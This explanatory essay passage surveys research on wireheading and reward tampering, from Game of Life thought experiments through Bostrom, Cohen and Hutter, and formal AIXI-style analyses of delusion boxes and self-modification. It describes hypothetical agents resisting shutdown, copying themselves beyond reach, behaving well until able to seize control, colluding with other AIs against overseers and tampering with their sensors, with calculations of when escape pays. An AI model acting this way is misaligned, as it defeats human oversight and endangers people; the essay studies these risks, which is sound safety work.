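The design is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead and all update at once by a fixed rule. Some patterns never change, such as the block, a square of four live cells. Others move, such as the glider, which travels diagonally. Larger patterns can work as computers. In cousin_it's design, one of these computers holds a description of its whole world, including itself, which a program can do through a technique called quining. It also has a register holding a single number, and a pair of guns that fire streams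 of gliders according to that number. The gliders build things when they collide.

The program searches for a proof that a particular number in the register will make the guns produce the outcome specified by its goal. It doesn't simulate the entire grid, which would be impossible for a computer that takes up only part of it. When it finds a proof, it puts the number in the register and halts. For a paperclip maker on a finite grid, with blocks as the paperclips, the outcome is a stable arrangement with as many blocks as possible.

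The first goal that cousin_it considered was an empty grid. If the guns are flexible enough, the program finds a number that leads to the destruction of everything, including the computer itself. This case is difficult for anyone who thinks such a program must really be pursuing a value in its own memory, because an empty grid has no memory in which that value could appear.

In the 2012 thread, Dmytry asked why the paperclip maker would not fire a glider at itself. The glider could change the cells that store the goal's definition so that the goal counted as achieved.

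cousin_it replied that the goal does not refer to any location inside the computer. He compared the program to one that searches for an integer satisfying an equation. Suppose a program is looking for a positive integer whose square is 49, and suppose that if it printed 12, a bystander would change the 49 on the blackboard to 144. The program squares 12, gets 144, sees that this is not 49, and moves on. What would later happen to the blackboard plays no part in the check. In the same way, the paperclip maker checks whether a number leads to a grid full of blocks. A number that leads to a glider striking its memory does not.

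Another user, Vladimir Nesov, made the point in terms of maps. An AI's map of the world shows events outside the AI, but it also shows the AI and the map itself, since these are part of the world too. "The grid is full of blocks" and "the AI's memory represents the grid as full of blocks" are therefore separate entries in the map. A goal can refer to only the first, just as the stamp robot's utility function can use one column of the table and ignore the other.

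One of Dmytry's answers was that cousin_it should define the equation before claiming that the glider failed to satisfy it. This is possible on the grid, because a block is a fixed arrangement of cells and blocks can be counted by checking cells. Nobody can do the same for paperclips or coffee, so his objection is much stronger in the real world.

He also pointed out that different states of the world can look identical in a machine's model. A detailed description of the grid avoids this problem, but any practical model leaves things out. Dmytry noted that human maps differ too. If a dying friend's mind were copied into an identical robot body, some people would say the friend had survived and others would say the friend had died. The problem is real, but it doesn't make the machine harmless. A machine whose model treated steel paperclips and painted wooden ones as the same would make whichever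 was easier to make. It would have the wrong goal, but it would still fill the world with objects and gain nothing by editing its records.

Dmytry put the paperclip maker in the same class as his virus-designing program, a narrow system with a simple mechanism that carries out its answer. Eugine_Nier accepted cousin_it's mathematics but also doubted how widely it applied. The program starts with a completely accurate model, takes no input from its surroundings, and uses an extremely inefficient search. Nesov suggested that the program could build a second machine with sensors, which could build a third based on what it observed. Eugine_Nier replied that this made it much less certain that the final machine would still be a paperclip maker.

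In the original post, cousin_it argued that sensors would appear whenever a goal required them. If the program had to move an unknown pattern 100 cells to the right, it would presumably build something to examine the pattern first. But Nesov warned in the comments that if each machine built a slightly worse successor, the errors could add up to a disaster over trillions of steps. cousin_it agreed and did not know how to solve this. In 2012 he again conceded that it was unsatisfying to leave the whole problem to the first machine, because nobody yet understood how AIs should sense the world and modify themselves.

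The example therefore refutes the general claim that any program which computes its goal from internal representations will count a change to those representations as success. But it assumes that the designer can define the goal exactly and give the machine a perfect description of its surroundings. It doesn't show that a learning machine in a messier world would keep its goal.

### When such a machine is dangerous

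Soares's robot has a goal about the outside world and threatens nobody. It counts only the stamps in its own inventory and looks only a turn or two ahead. Nick Hay's story *The Stamp Collecting Device*, quoted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, describes a far more dangerous version. Hay's device also counts stamps in an internal model, but it has internet access and a year to act. It picks the sequence of outputs that leads to the most stamps, and the world ends up filled with them. The comparison suggests four conditions for danger, in addition to a utility function on the right variable.

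The machine needs an accurate model for its plans to work. Soares claims only that the robot will tend to accumulate stamps if its model is correlated with the world and it acts on the model's predictions. A machine with a poor model could still do damage by accident, but its plans would tend to fail, including any plan to overcome human resistance.

It also needs some means of action. An internet connection may be enough, because messages can move money, software and people. But intelligence doesn't guarantee control over the surroundings, a problem Alex Flint considered in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021). One commenter on Flint's post thought it was easy to build a machine that draws a smiley face on an empty grid, but provably impossible to build one that succeeds on every grid, because another part of the grid might contain an identical machine meant to draw a frowning face,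 and they could not both succeed. cousin_it's first example also assumes that the grid is empty except for the computer.

The scope of the goal matters. A machine that counts only the stamps in a small box has little use for more resources once the box is full, except to make sure of its count, while one that counts all stamps everywhere always has more to gain. Armstrong argued in his thread that most goals benefit from more resources, that humans use resources inefficiently by the standard of such a goal, and that most goals an AI could have are not friendly to humans. If the AI could kill everyone using very few resources and at very little risk, it would do better by taking control of the resources than by trading for them. He stated as an assumption that killing everyone would take so few resources, and much of the argument depends on it.

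A long time horizon makes it worthwhile to gather resources before using them. Suppose a machine can collect one stamp a day, or spend ten days building a press and then print ten a day. Over T days, the first plan yields T stamps and the second yields 10 × (T − 10). The press is worth building only if the horizon is longer than about eleven days, so a machine that looks two days ahead would never build it. Over a year, the press yields 3,550 stamps instead of 365.

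*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine capable of all this would not necessarily see that stamps are not worth it, as some people expect. Hay's device makes the thesis easy to picture, because it only compares numbers of stamps and never evaluates whether stamps matter. But Wei Dai, another participant in Armstrong's thread, pointed out that different ways of building an AI restrict the goals it could have. A computer copy of a human brain, for example, would start with roughly human motives. The thesis is most useful for predicting danger if engineers can build a general-purpose optimizer that accepts almost any goal, and he thought it too early to assume that they could.

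### How the machine gets the right variable

The columns in the stamp robot's table already have labels. Soares likewise begins with a model that contains a figure for the stamps in the inventory, and a program that already ranks actions by that figure. He explains why the robot would then refuse to tamper with its counter, but not how anyone gave it that utility function. One reader complained that he had passed over the unfinished work of designing algorithms that keep a machine's goals tied to the world. Another question is what makes a variable in a learned model stand for stamps at all.

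As with the workshop machine, ordinary experience does little to make the robot value the right variable, because the inventory and the counter usually rise together. Designers would have to include cases where the two differ, such as the offer to edit the counter, and what the robot learned would then depend on how they scored its choice. If they took the score from the counter, accepting the edit would earn ten points and taking the stamp would earn one, so training would favour tampering. If they counted the stamps by hand, taking the stamp would score higher, which would rule out a goal about the counter. The robot could still learn either a goal about the stamps or a goal about the number the designers write down.

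## The case that an agent seeking only its own reward is also dangerous

Suppose the stamp robot learns to want a high number from its designers, regardless of what is in its inventory. Dmytry would expect it to find a way to generate the number on its own and then lose interest in everything else. But the number reaches the robot through a physical process in which someone writes it down, a program reads it, and a cable carries it to the robot's memory. People can correct the program, cut the cable or switch the robot off, so a robot that plans ahead has a reason to stop them.

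An agent that seeks only its reward signal can still acquire instrumental goals about the outside world, because the signal depends on cables, electricity and what other people do. Ring and Orseau showed that agents built to maximize reward would choose the delusion box, as Hibbard reports, but what such an agent does afterwards is a separate question. According to *what is wireheading*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, wireheading could be harmless if the AI then stopped doing anything, but it could be a serious problem if a powerful AI took steps to prevent anyone from interrupting it.

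### Bostrom's reward maximizer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is to maximize its total future reward, with later reward counting for less. John Danaher, who summarized the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that programmers could easily give an AI this goal, unlike a goal such as making people happy. Dmytry's objection that nobody knows how to write the goal down does not apply here, because programmers don't have to define happiness, coffee or a paperclip.

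Bostrom describes an AI that takes control of its reward circuit and holds the signal at maximum strength. Danaher compares it to a drug addict, who may put a great deal of time, effort and ingenuity into getting the next dose. Similarly, the AI would seize all available resources to keep its signal high. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, in which an AI builds a vast apparatus to serve a simple goal and uses up what people need to live.

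Designers could try telling the AI to stop once it is 95 per cent sure of success. Bostrom replies that the AI might reach 95 per cent in a way that people would not consider reasonable. Danaher did not know what to make of this, because it is hard to judge which far-fetched possibilities to take seriously when an AI is far more capable than people. The argument also relies on Bostrom's view that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since an AI without that advantage might want the resources but fail to get them.

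### What a longer future is worth

The addict needs another dose because the last one wears off. It is less obvious why an AI that already holds its reward signal at maximum would need more resources, since it cannot make the signal any stronger, but a short calculation explains why.

Suppose the agent receives the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Before each new step there is a probability d that someone shuts it down for good, after which it receives nothing. The discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. If V is the expected value of all the agent's reward from now on, then

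V = 1 + g(1 − d)V

The agent collects 1 immediately. With probability 1 − d it is in the same position one step later, and that position counts for g times as much. Solving for V gives

V = 1 / (1 − g(1 − d))

Suppose the agent could cut its risk of being shut down from 1 in 100 per step to 1 in 10,000, perhaps by copying itself to computers that nobody else can reach. If the attempt fails, people shut it down immediately and it gets no more reward. The attempt is worthwhile for the agent if the chance of success is greater than the future reward it expects without trying, divided by the future reward it expects if it succeeds.

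| Discount factor g | Value when d = 0.01 | Value when d = 0.0001 | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.99 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 909 | 10% |
| 0.999999 | 100 | 9,901 | 1% |

All four agents have a perfect signal from the start. The short-sighted agent at the top gains almost nothing from safety and would need to be almost certain of success before it tried anything. With g = 0.999, safety is worth ten times as much as the present arrangement, so the agent should accept a 90% chance of immediate shutdown to get it. It would also go about 200 steps without reward while it prepared. An agent can therefore have all the reward it wants now and still gain a great deal from safety.

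An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 looks roughly 1,000 steps ahead, which is about 17 minutes if a step lasts a second and nearly three years if it lasts a day. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines a reward-maximizing agent that takes only one action and receives one reward. It would tamper with its sensor if it could, but it would have no later reward to protect. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make investment in infrastructure less valuable.

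RedFishBlueFish suggested that an AI that cares only about its perceptions should not much mind being shut down. But the agent in the calculation compares its plans before any shutdown, and a plan that ends in early shutdown has fewer rewards to add up, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it minds nothing once it is off. The suggestion does hold for some other ways of scoring. If the agent maximizes its average reward over only the steps when it is running, an early shutdown doesn't lower its score. If the agent loses a point at each step, as when designers want a robot to finish quickly, the values become −91 and −909, and it prefers the higher shutdown risk unless it can also change the signal.

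The calculation also suggests that people might reduce the danger by letting the agent keep its perfect signal, which would give it little reason to fight them if the shutdown risk were already low. If that risk is 1 in 10,000 and g is 0.999, perfect safety would raise the agent's value only from 909 to 1,000, so the agent should try to achieve it only if the chance of success is above 91 per cent. But an agent with g = 0.999999 could raise its value from 9,901 to 1,000,000, so even a 1 per cent chance would be enough.

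### The box and the camera

Bostrom starts with an AI that already has a goal about its reward signal. In "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would arrive at such a goal by investigating where its reward comes from. Cohen explained the argument at length on the Hear This Idea podcast (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), and he and Hutter wrote a short version that The Decoder republished.

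In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. This removes the usual worry that the designers are measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a finished model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward it receives.

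After a while, at least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is nearer to the agent's computation. The two models have always made the same prediction, just as apricots and button presses always went together in Arbital's example.

The agent can use a sheet of paper to test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent writes 0.9 on the paper and holds it in front of the lens. If reward follows the box, the agent will receive 0.6. It receives 0.9, so the box hypothesis is false, and from then on the agent's best plans target what the camera sees.

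An interviewer wondered whether designers could block this by holding up paper themselves during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. The hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button" would then fit the data too. He thought enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis so unwieldy that the agent would never consider it, and he wanted researchers to look into the idea.

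An agent that has accepted the camera hypothesis wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. In the article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans among the things that might damage the camera. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would want to put all the usable energy on Earth into fortifying the camera. People need some of that energy to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that people will not survive if the agent is capable enough to win the competition for it.

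The interviewer who had suggested holding up paper also asked whether the difference between the box and the camera matters, since any agent that fears interruption might try to take control. Cohen agreed that an agent that believed the box hypothesis might also seek power. But the number on the box measures how good the world is, so that agent could raise it only by improving the world. If the reward depended on how satisfied a particular person was, taking over the world might well lower it. An agent that believes its reward is the number the camera sees can raise that number without satisfying anyone.

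### What the conclusion assumes

Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions and is only as strong as the weakest of them. The first is that a very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must spend the early attempts working out what scores points. A system built for one narrow task could manage without doing this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) expects the more general kind of system to notice opportunities for tampering, because people can already see how rewriting a reward program would raise the reward, and in principle an advanced system could see it too.

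Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If one hypothesis were a billion times more likely than the other, and the agent cared only about its next five rewards, testing them would waste time. If the two were about equally plausible and the agent had a long future, an easy test would clearly be worthwhile. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce agents that reason like this, but he doesn't consider it inevitable, because he has designed one that reasons differently. He also describes a pessimistic agent that keeps many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts. At least one model will predict disaster for a plan as novel as seizing power, so the agent keeps to familiar plans.

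The argument also assumes that the agent does not begin with an overwhelming preference for the box hypothesis. Cohen admits that a chess program probably would have such a preference. "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer evaluates my games, and I could interfere with it", and a program that can only choose moves has almost no way to test the second idea. Everitt and Hutter make the opposite point with a chess player clever enough to make its sensors always report a win, but their player can move a limb and reach the sensors. An agent whose work involves computers and cameras must model them anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little to its model. Still, nobody can work out by argument how strongly a particular trained system would prefer one hypothesis, and this is the assumption most likely to vary from system to system.

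The assumption that an agent can run experiments without giving up much reward is easier to accept. Holding up a sheet of paper takes a moment, and a brilliant agent should be able to think of other tests that are just as quick. Short-sighted agents are again an exception, because a test that takes one step uses up a fifth of the time an agent cares about if it looks only five steps ahead, but almost none if it looks a million steps ahead.

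Next, the agent must have some possible course of action that would give it lasting control over its reward. The interviewers pressed Cohen hardest on this point, asking why the agent wouldn't just change a few lines of its own code, which looks far easier than building a defence against comets. He answered that if people noticed the change, they would shut the machine down and the agent would lose all its later reward, so a far-sighted agent would also have to prevent their interference. He added that on the camera hypothesis, editing its own program achieves nothing, because the edit does not change what the camera sees. Dmytry's claim that any change to the function counts as success therefore fails even for an agent that cares only about its inputs.

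Cohen's answer depends on people noticing the hack and objecting to it. If an agent raised its reward in a way that its operators either tolerated or never detected, its shutdown risk would stay low and it would have less reason to act against them. Cohen also doubts that weaker agents would give much warning. People will switch off an agent that cannot yet take control if it does anything that looks bad, so its best plan is to behave well for now. That prediction applies only to agents that judge their own chances well, and others might try too early and get caught.

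Finally, Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that can be won. An interviewer objected that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but his assumption concerns an agent much more capable than its opponents, and none of those groups had that advantage.

### Other AIs

People might also use capable AIs of their own to keep such an agent in check. Cohen thinks this would fail if those AIs seek reward too. The advanced agent could offer to build a helper that would take control and guarantee all of them maximum reward forever, as long as the overseeing AIs didn't interfere. Two equally capable agents could make a similar deal, since the same defence against comets would protect both their reward signals. When an interviewer suggested rewarding one agent for thwarting the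 other, Cohen replied that the balance between them would break down as soon as either gained a small advantage.

He treats the offer as one that no overseer would refuse. But an overseer that accepted would be relying on a more capable agent to keep its promise after nobody was left to enforce it. An overseer that couldn't check the helper's code might do better to report the offer, particularly if people rewarded it for doing so.

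These cases bear on another part of RedFishBlueFish's dilemma, the point that an AI concerned only with its own perceptions should not care what later AIs do. That seems right, but a reward-seeker still has a reason to behave well in training if this keeps it running until it can secure its own reward. It also has a reason to cooperate with any other AI that would help it do so. If its reward ends for good when training ends, it has neither reason.

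### Agents that get stuck and agents that refuse

Some people expect wireheading to disable an AI. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the most common failure of advanced AI might be to "brick" itself by discovering how to wirehead and then ignoring every command. On this view, stronger safeguards would only delay the failure, since a more intelligent agent would get past them.

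Experience with people and animals lends this some support. *What is wireheading* says that some of the rats with electrodes in their brains kept pressing the lever until they died of hunger or thirst. They did nothing to protect the lever or themselves. *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta, suggests that people can't think straight during an intense drug high because the brain's reward system probably takes part in ordinary thinking, so a flood of dopamine disrupts it. The writer concluded only that a wireheading AI might or might not be dangerous. A computer can keep its planning program separate from the memory that holds the reward, so setting the reward to its maximum need not impair its planning. An agent that foresaw such damage would also count the lost reward against any plan that would cause it.

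Tomasik (2014) distinguishes simple learners from agents with explicit beliefs about the world. A simple learner may wirehead by accident and get stuck, achieving little, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. He thinks such systems are generally too limited to cause human extinction, and that even an AI with an animal's intelligence and the goal of shooting people would lose to human armies.

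Tomasik expects the more sophisticated agents, which want the world to be a certain way, to refuse to wirehead for the same reason that Soares's original robot refuses edits to its counter. He thinks these agents might be able to seize control of the Earth's resources, and that most of them would have reason to spread into space.

On this account, only AIs that don't wirehead are dangerous, which is close to what Dmytry believed. But the agents that Bostrom and Cohen describe use a detailed world model to get more reward. Tomasik mentions that an agent can use a model this way, but when he predicts what AIs will do, he considers only learners without a world model and agents with goals about the world.

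His explanation of why some agents refuse to wirehead has a similar gap. He suggests that an agent wireheads if it judges an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, and refuses if it judges by the one it has now. This explains why an agent might leave its own code alone, but not what its current function measures. If that function counts future camera readings, the agent can judge every plan by it, never touch its code, and still cover the lens with paper. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all goal-seeking systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. An agent that wants high camera readings would count removing the paper as corruption and try to prevent it.

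Tomasik called his argument speculative and said he had heard of real AIs that wireheaded. When he asked the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber pointed out that those that didn't would survive. Developers will presumably discard a system that stares at a light bulb, but they would keep a reward-seeker that kept doing useful work and tampered with its reward only when it was safe to do so.

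### Would training produce a reward-seeker?

The best-known criticism of this argument is that a system trained with reward does not necessarily want reward. One of Cohen's interviewers raised it, citing Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", and compared training to breeding dogs. If someone breeds from the best performer in each litter, the dogs get better at the task, but none of them learns that there was a competition or wants to win it.

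Cohen gave two answers. First, an agent that has to succeed at one new game after another needs some observation that indicates what it is supposed to achieve, such as the score on the screen. Any such observation has a physical source that the agent can interfere with. For example, an assistant might look for users saying "perfect, that's great", and it could then try to control what its microphone picks up. Second, a system is unlikely to collect far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to.

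The second answer is weaker than it sounds, because a robot that wants stamps could earn a high score without caring about reward, just as a person who loves chess can win a lot of prize money without caring about money. Cohen would describe that robot as convinced that reward comes only from stamps. He accepts that such agents are possible, and his assumption about the two hypotheses fails for them. His first answer is harder to dismiss, but it applies to agents that keep learning from feedback while they work. A system that receives no feedback after training may have nothing comparable to interfere with, though Cohen expects such systems to be less useful for some kinds of work.

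Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. Cohen's explanation is that evolution is slow and selects only on lives actually lived. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a world model could test an agent's behaviour in imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, and correct any behaviour that would earn less reward. That makes a goal about reward more likely, but only if the imagined situations include opportunities to tamper and the algorithm scores tampering as a success.

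### Keeping the horizon short

Because the danger depends so much on how far ahead the agent looks, Cohen proposes building agents that look only a little way ahead. He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to increase its reward over the next hour. But the designers would have to be careful about how the hour ends, because an agent that could break the clock in an hour and a half might be able to extend the period in which reward counts. The safe limit therefore depends on how long it would take the agent to break the clock.

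He has also worked on a design that seals the agent in a room with a human operator, who asks questions and gives rewards. The agent can only display text, and it cares only about the reward it receives before the operator leaves. It might flatter or mislead the operator to get more reward, but it would have no reason to plan for anything after the operator leaves. It can still become knowledgeable, because it can learn from all its earlier sessions.

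This design makes the agent much less useful, because it can affect the world only through what the operator understands and remembers. Cohen describes reinforcement learning as the way to make a machine pursue a long-term goal without simply imitating a person. The people who most need such an agent are therefore likely to want a longer horizon than would be safe.

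## When formal agents deceive their own sensors

The case against reward-seekers depends partly on guesses about what a clever agent would work out. Some computer scientists have reduced the guesswork by defining an agent exactly, giving it a way to tamper with its observations, and calculating whether tampering scores higher. Ring and Orseau did this for four kinds of agent in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

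### Four agents and a delusion box

All four are variants of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal reward-seeker. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o. Its history h is the full list of actions and observations so far. The symbol ρ stands for the agent's beliefs about its environment, so ρ(o | ha) is the probability it gives to observing o if it takes action a after history h. A utility function u gives each history a number, and a weight w sets how much each future step counts. The agent picks the action with the highest value V, which follows two rules:

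V(h) = w × u(h) + the highest V(ha) for any action a

V(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × V(hao)

The first rule adds the utility of the present moment to the value of the best next action. The second averages over everything the agent might observe after that action, where hao is the history h followed by the action a and the observation o. No computer could do the full calculation, but an agent that always finds the best strategy shows where perfect reasoning would lead.

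The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. When the environment sends out an observation oₑ, the agent receives

o = d(oₑ)

where d is a small program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first d changes nothing. In the workshop, the agent could write a program that replaces every camera image with a picture of a full tray. It doesn't know about the box in advance, but after exploring for a while it gives some probability P to the box's existence.

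The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed condition, which can happen only once | Shows itself the shortest sequence that meets the condition |
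| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations it had considered improbable | Avoids using it consistently |

For the reward-seeker, the choice comes down to a short inequality. In the version given by Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, r is the average reward the agent gets without the box. Per step,

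value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

The first line counts a reward of 1 if the box exists and nothing if it doesn't. The second line counts r if the box exists and a perfect 1 if it doesn't. Both lines lean towards honest work, yet the box still wins once P is greater than rP + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.6 the threshold is about 0.71, and for r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. The agent can bring P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring, so it will eventually use the box unless honest work earns a perfect reward. The threshold is an upper bound, so the agent may switch at a lower P. For example, if honest work earned 0.6 whether or not there was a box, and trying to use a missing box earned nothing, the agent would switch as soon as P passed 0.6.

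The goal-seeker needs much less evidence, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly but could fake the necessary observations in three. Faking is worth at least P × 1/8 and honest work at most 1/1,024, so the agent fakes its success once P is above 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

Only the knowledge-seeker has a reason to keep looking at the world. It gains when an observation rules out environments it had thought possible, and it learns little from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2014) objected that such agents are a very special case and would still take harmful instrumental actions. He also pointed out that the argument may need a box that cannot produce random observations. Random noise would keep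 surprising the agent without giving it useful knowledge. In a similar case from practice, researchers gave a curiosity-driven agent a "noisy TV" and a way to change the channel. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a paper on learning agents, describes this earlier experiment and classes the TV as a source of reward that the agent controls and that does nothing for its task.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their comparison with drug use is more precise than most. The reward-seeker has to falsify only one number, its reward, so it can leave its other observations alone and keep its ability to reason. After securing its reward, it would therefore still be able to notice someone approaching the switch. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which blinds them.

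### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far these agents risk nothing by using the box, because the environment cannot change them. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and change the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its program is the original one and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau considered a simplified case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeker with only one other program. This "simpleton" always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0, while the original program keeps it at 1. The reward is therefore 1 when the original program is intact and 0 when it isn't, which is exactly the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is best for both. The argument covers an agent that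 already knows its environment, but they thought it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

This gives Bostrom's addict a formal counterpart. It doesn't show that the addict would hurt anyone, because what a survival agent does depends on what threatens it. In one of the paper's examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent chooses a certain action, then restores it. After enough deletions, the survival agent never tries that action again, even if it has since become safe. Ring and Orseau mention that a goal-seeker that wants to use the box undisturbed could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. These options would affect people nearby very differently.

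The other two agents fit the pattern less well. A prediction-seeker has to look at the world to avoid danger, but it may wrongly predict anything it sees there. A knowledge-seeker also has a reason to protect its program, since a simpleton learns nothing, but staying alive alone doesn't satisfy it.

### Computing utility from a learned model

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker and goal-seeker get their utility directly from observations. Hibbard proposed a step in between. The agent first infers a model q₀ from its history, by choosing the program q that maximizes

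P(h | q) × ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that the program would have produced the agent's history, and ρ(q) is the probability the agent gave that program beforehand. Hibbard sets ρ(q) to 2 to the power of minus the program's length, so that a shorter explanation beats a longer one that fits equally well. The model has internal states z, which describe things such as how many paperclips are in the tray. The agent then calculates

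u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

This is an ordinary expected utility, with the model's internal states as the outcomes. Observations still matter, but only as evidence about z.

Hibbard gave two worked examples using true-or-false variables. The simpler one can be pictured as a light that stays on or off for four steps, after which a coin toss sets it for the next four. At each step, the agent guesses the light's next state and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. The agent also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces its observation of the light with any observation it chooses.

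During training, the agent turns the switch on for a step or two, then off again, and finds the light as it was before. Because the agent had overwritten its own observation, the observation can't have stored the light's state, so the shortest adequate model has to include a separate variable that did. Hibbard defines the utility function in terms of "the environment variable that is observed", which in the finished model matches the light and not the picture.

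An agent that watches the light can predict it with certainty on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so its average utility is (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the picture up, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5. An agent that got utility for matching its own observation would put up the picture instead, because it could set the picture to agree with its guess every time.

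| Utility depends on | Watch the light | Leave the picture up |
|---|---|---|
| The light, as the model represents it | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |

The model-based agent avoids the picture because it needs information, but it needs to look only once every four steps, just after the coin toss. On the other three steps it already knows the light's state, so putting up a picture would neither help nor harm it. Hibbard acknowledged more generally that once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable environment, it no longer places a higher value on continued observation. The agent still gains nothing from the delusion, which is the important difference between it and a reward-seeker.

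In Hibbard's other example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent never observes directly and has to infer from two that it can observe. At each step, the usual pattern has a 1 per cent chance of breaking, so old information gradually becomes less reliable. Hibbard proved that this agent, too, does not alter its observations. He admitted that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents.

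He did prove a more general result about agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent would never choose to replace its way of making decisions, including its utility function, under three assumptions:

- The agent discounts the future at a constant rate.
- The environment cannot read or change the agent's program.
- The agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. A replacement program could score higher by the agent's present standards only by making a better choice at some later point. But the present program already makes the best choice by those standards at every point, so no replacement can score higher.

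Hibbard noted that the result isn't specific to model-based utility functions. A reward-seeker would also preserve its utility function and keep using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau made a similar remark about the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Requiring that proof would not stop the program from using the box.

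### A model can include the sensor

Everitt and Hutter showed in an appendix to their 2016 paper that computing utility from a model does not necessarily prevent wireheading. A complete model of the world includes the agent's sensors, so a utility function can refer to them.

They split the state of the world into two parts. The inner state contains everything except the sensor's distortion, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The distortion is a function that turns the true reward into the reward the agent receives. If utility depends only on the inner state, the distortion doesn't affect it, and the agent has no reason to change the distortion. But a designer could also define utility as the reward after distortion. This is a valid function of the modelled state too, and an agent with it would get the most utility by fixing the sensor at its maximum.

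Soares's robot differs in the same way from an otherwise identical robot that values its counter. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differed in spirit from theirs, though they thought a similar argument applied to both. In both cases, what the utility function refers to protects the agent against deceiving its own sensors.

### Judging a change by present or future standards

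Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it should make the change depends on which utility function evaluates the result. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of deciding.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function and assumes it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it changes. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts how a change would affect its behaviour.

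Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the program plays one game per step and wins half of them, getting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it carries on, its total expected utility is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose also that after typing the command it would stop trying and lose every game.

| How the agent judges | Carry on | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
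| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each row. The hedonistic agent always does best by giving itself the utility function that always returns 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent makes only changes that leave it acting just as well by its original standards. Hibbard had proved only that at least one of the best strategies avoids self-modification. The new theorem covers all of them, regardless of how the agent breaks ties. It assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the environment depend directly on the changes it makes to itself.

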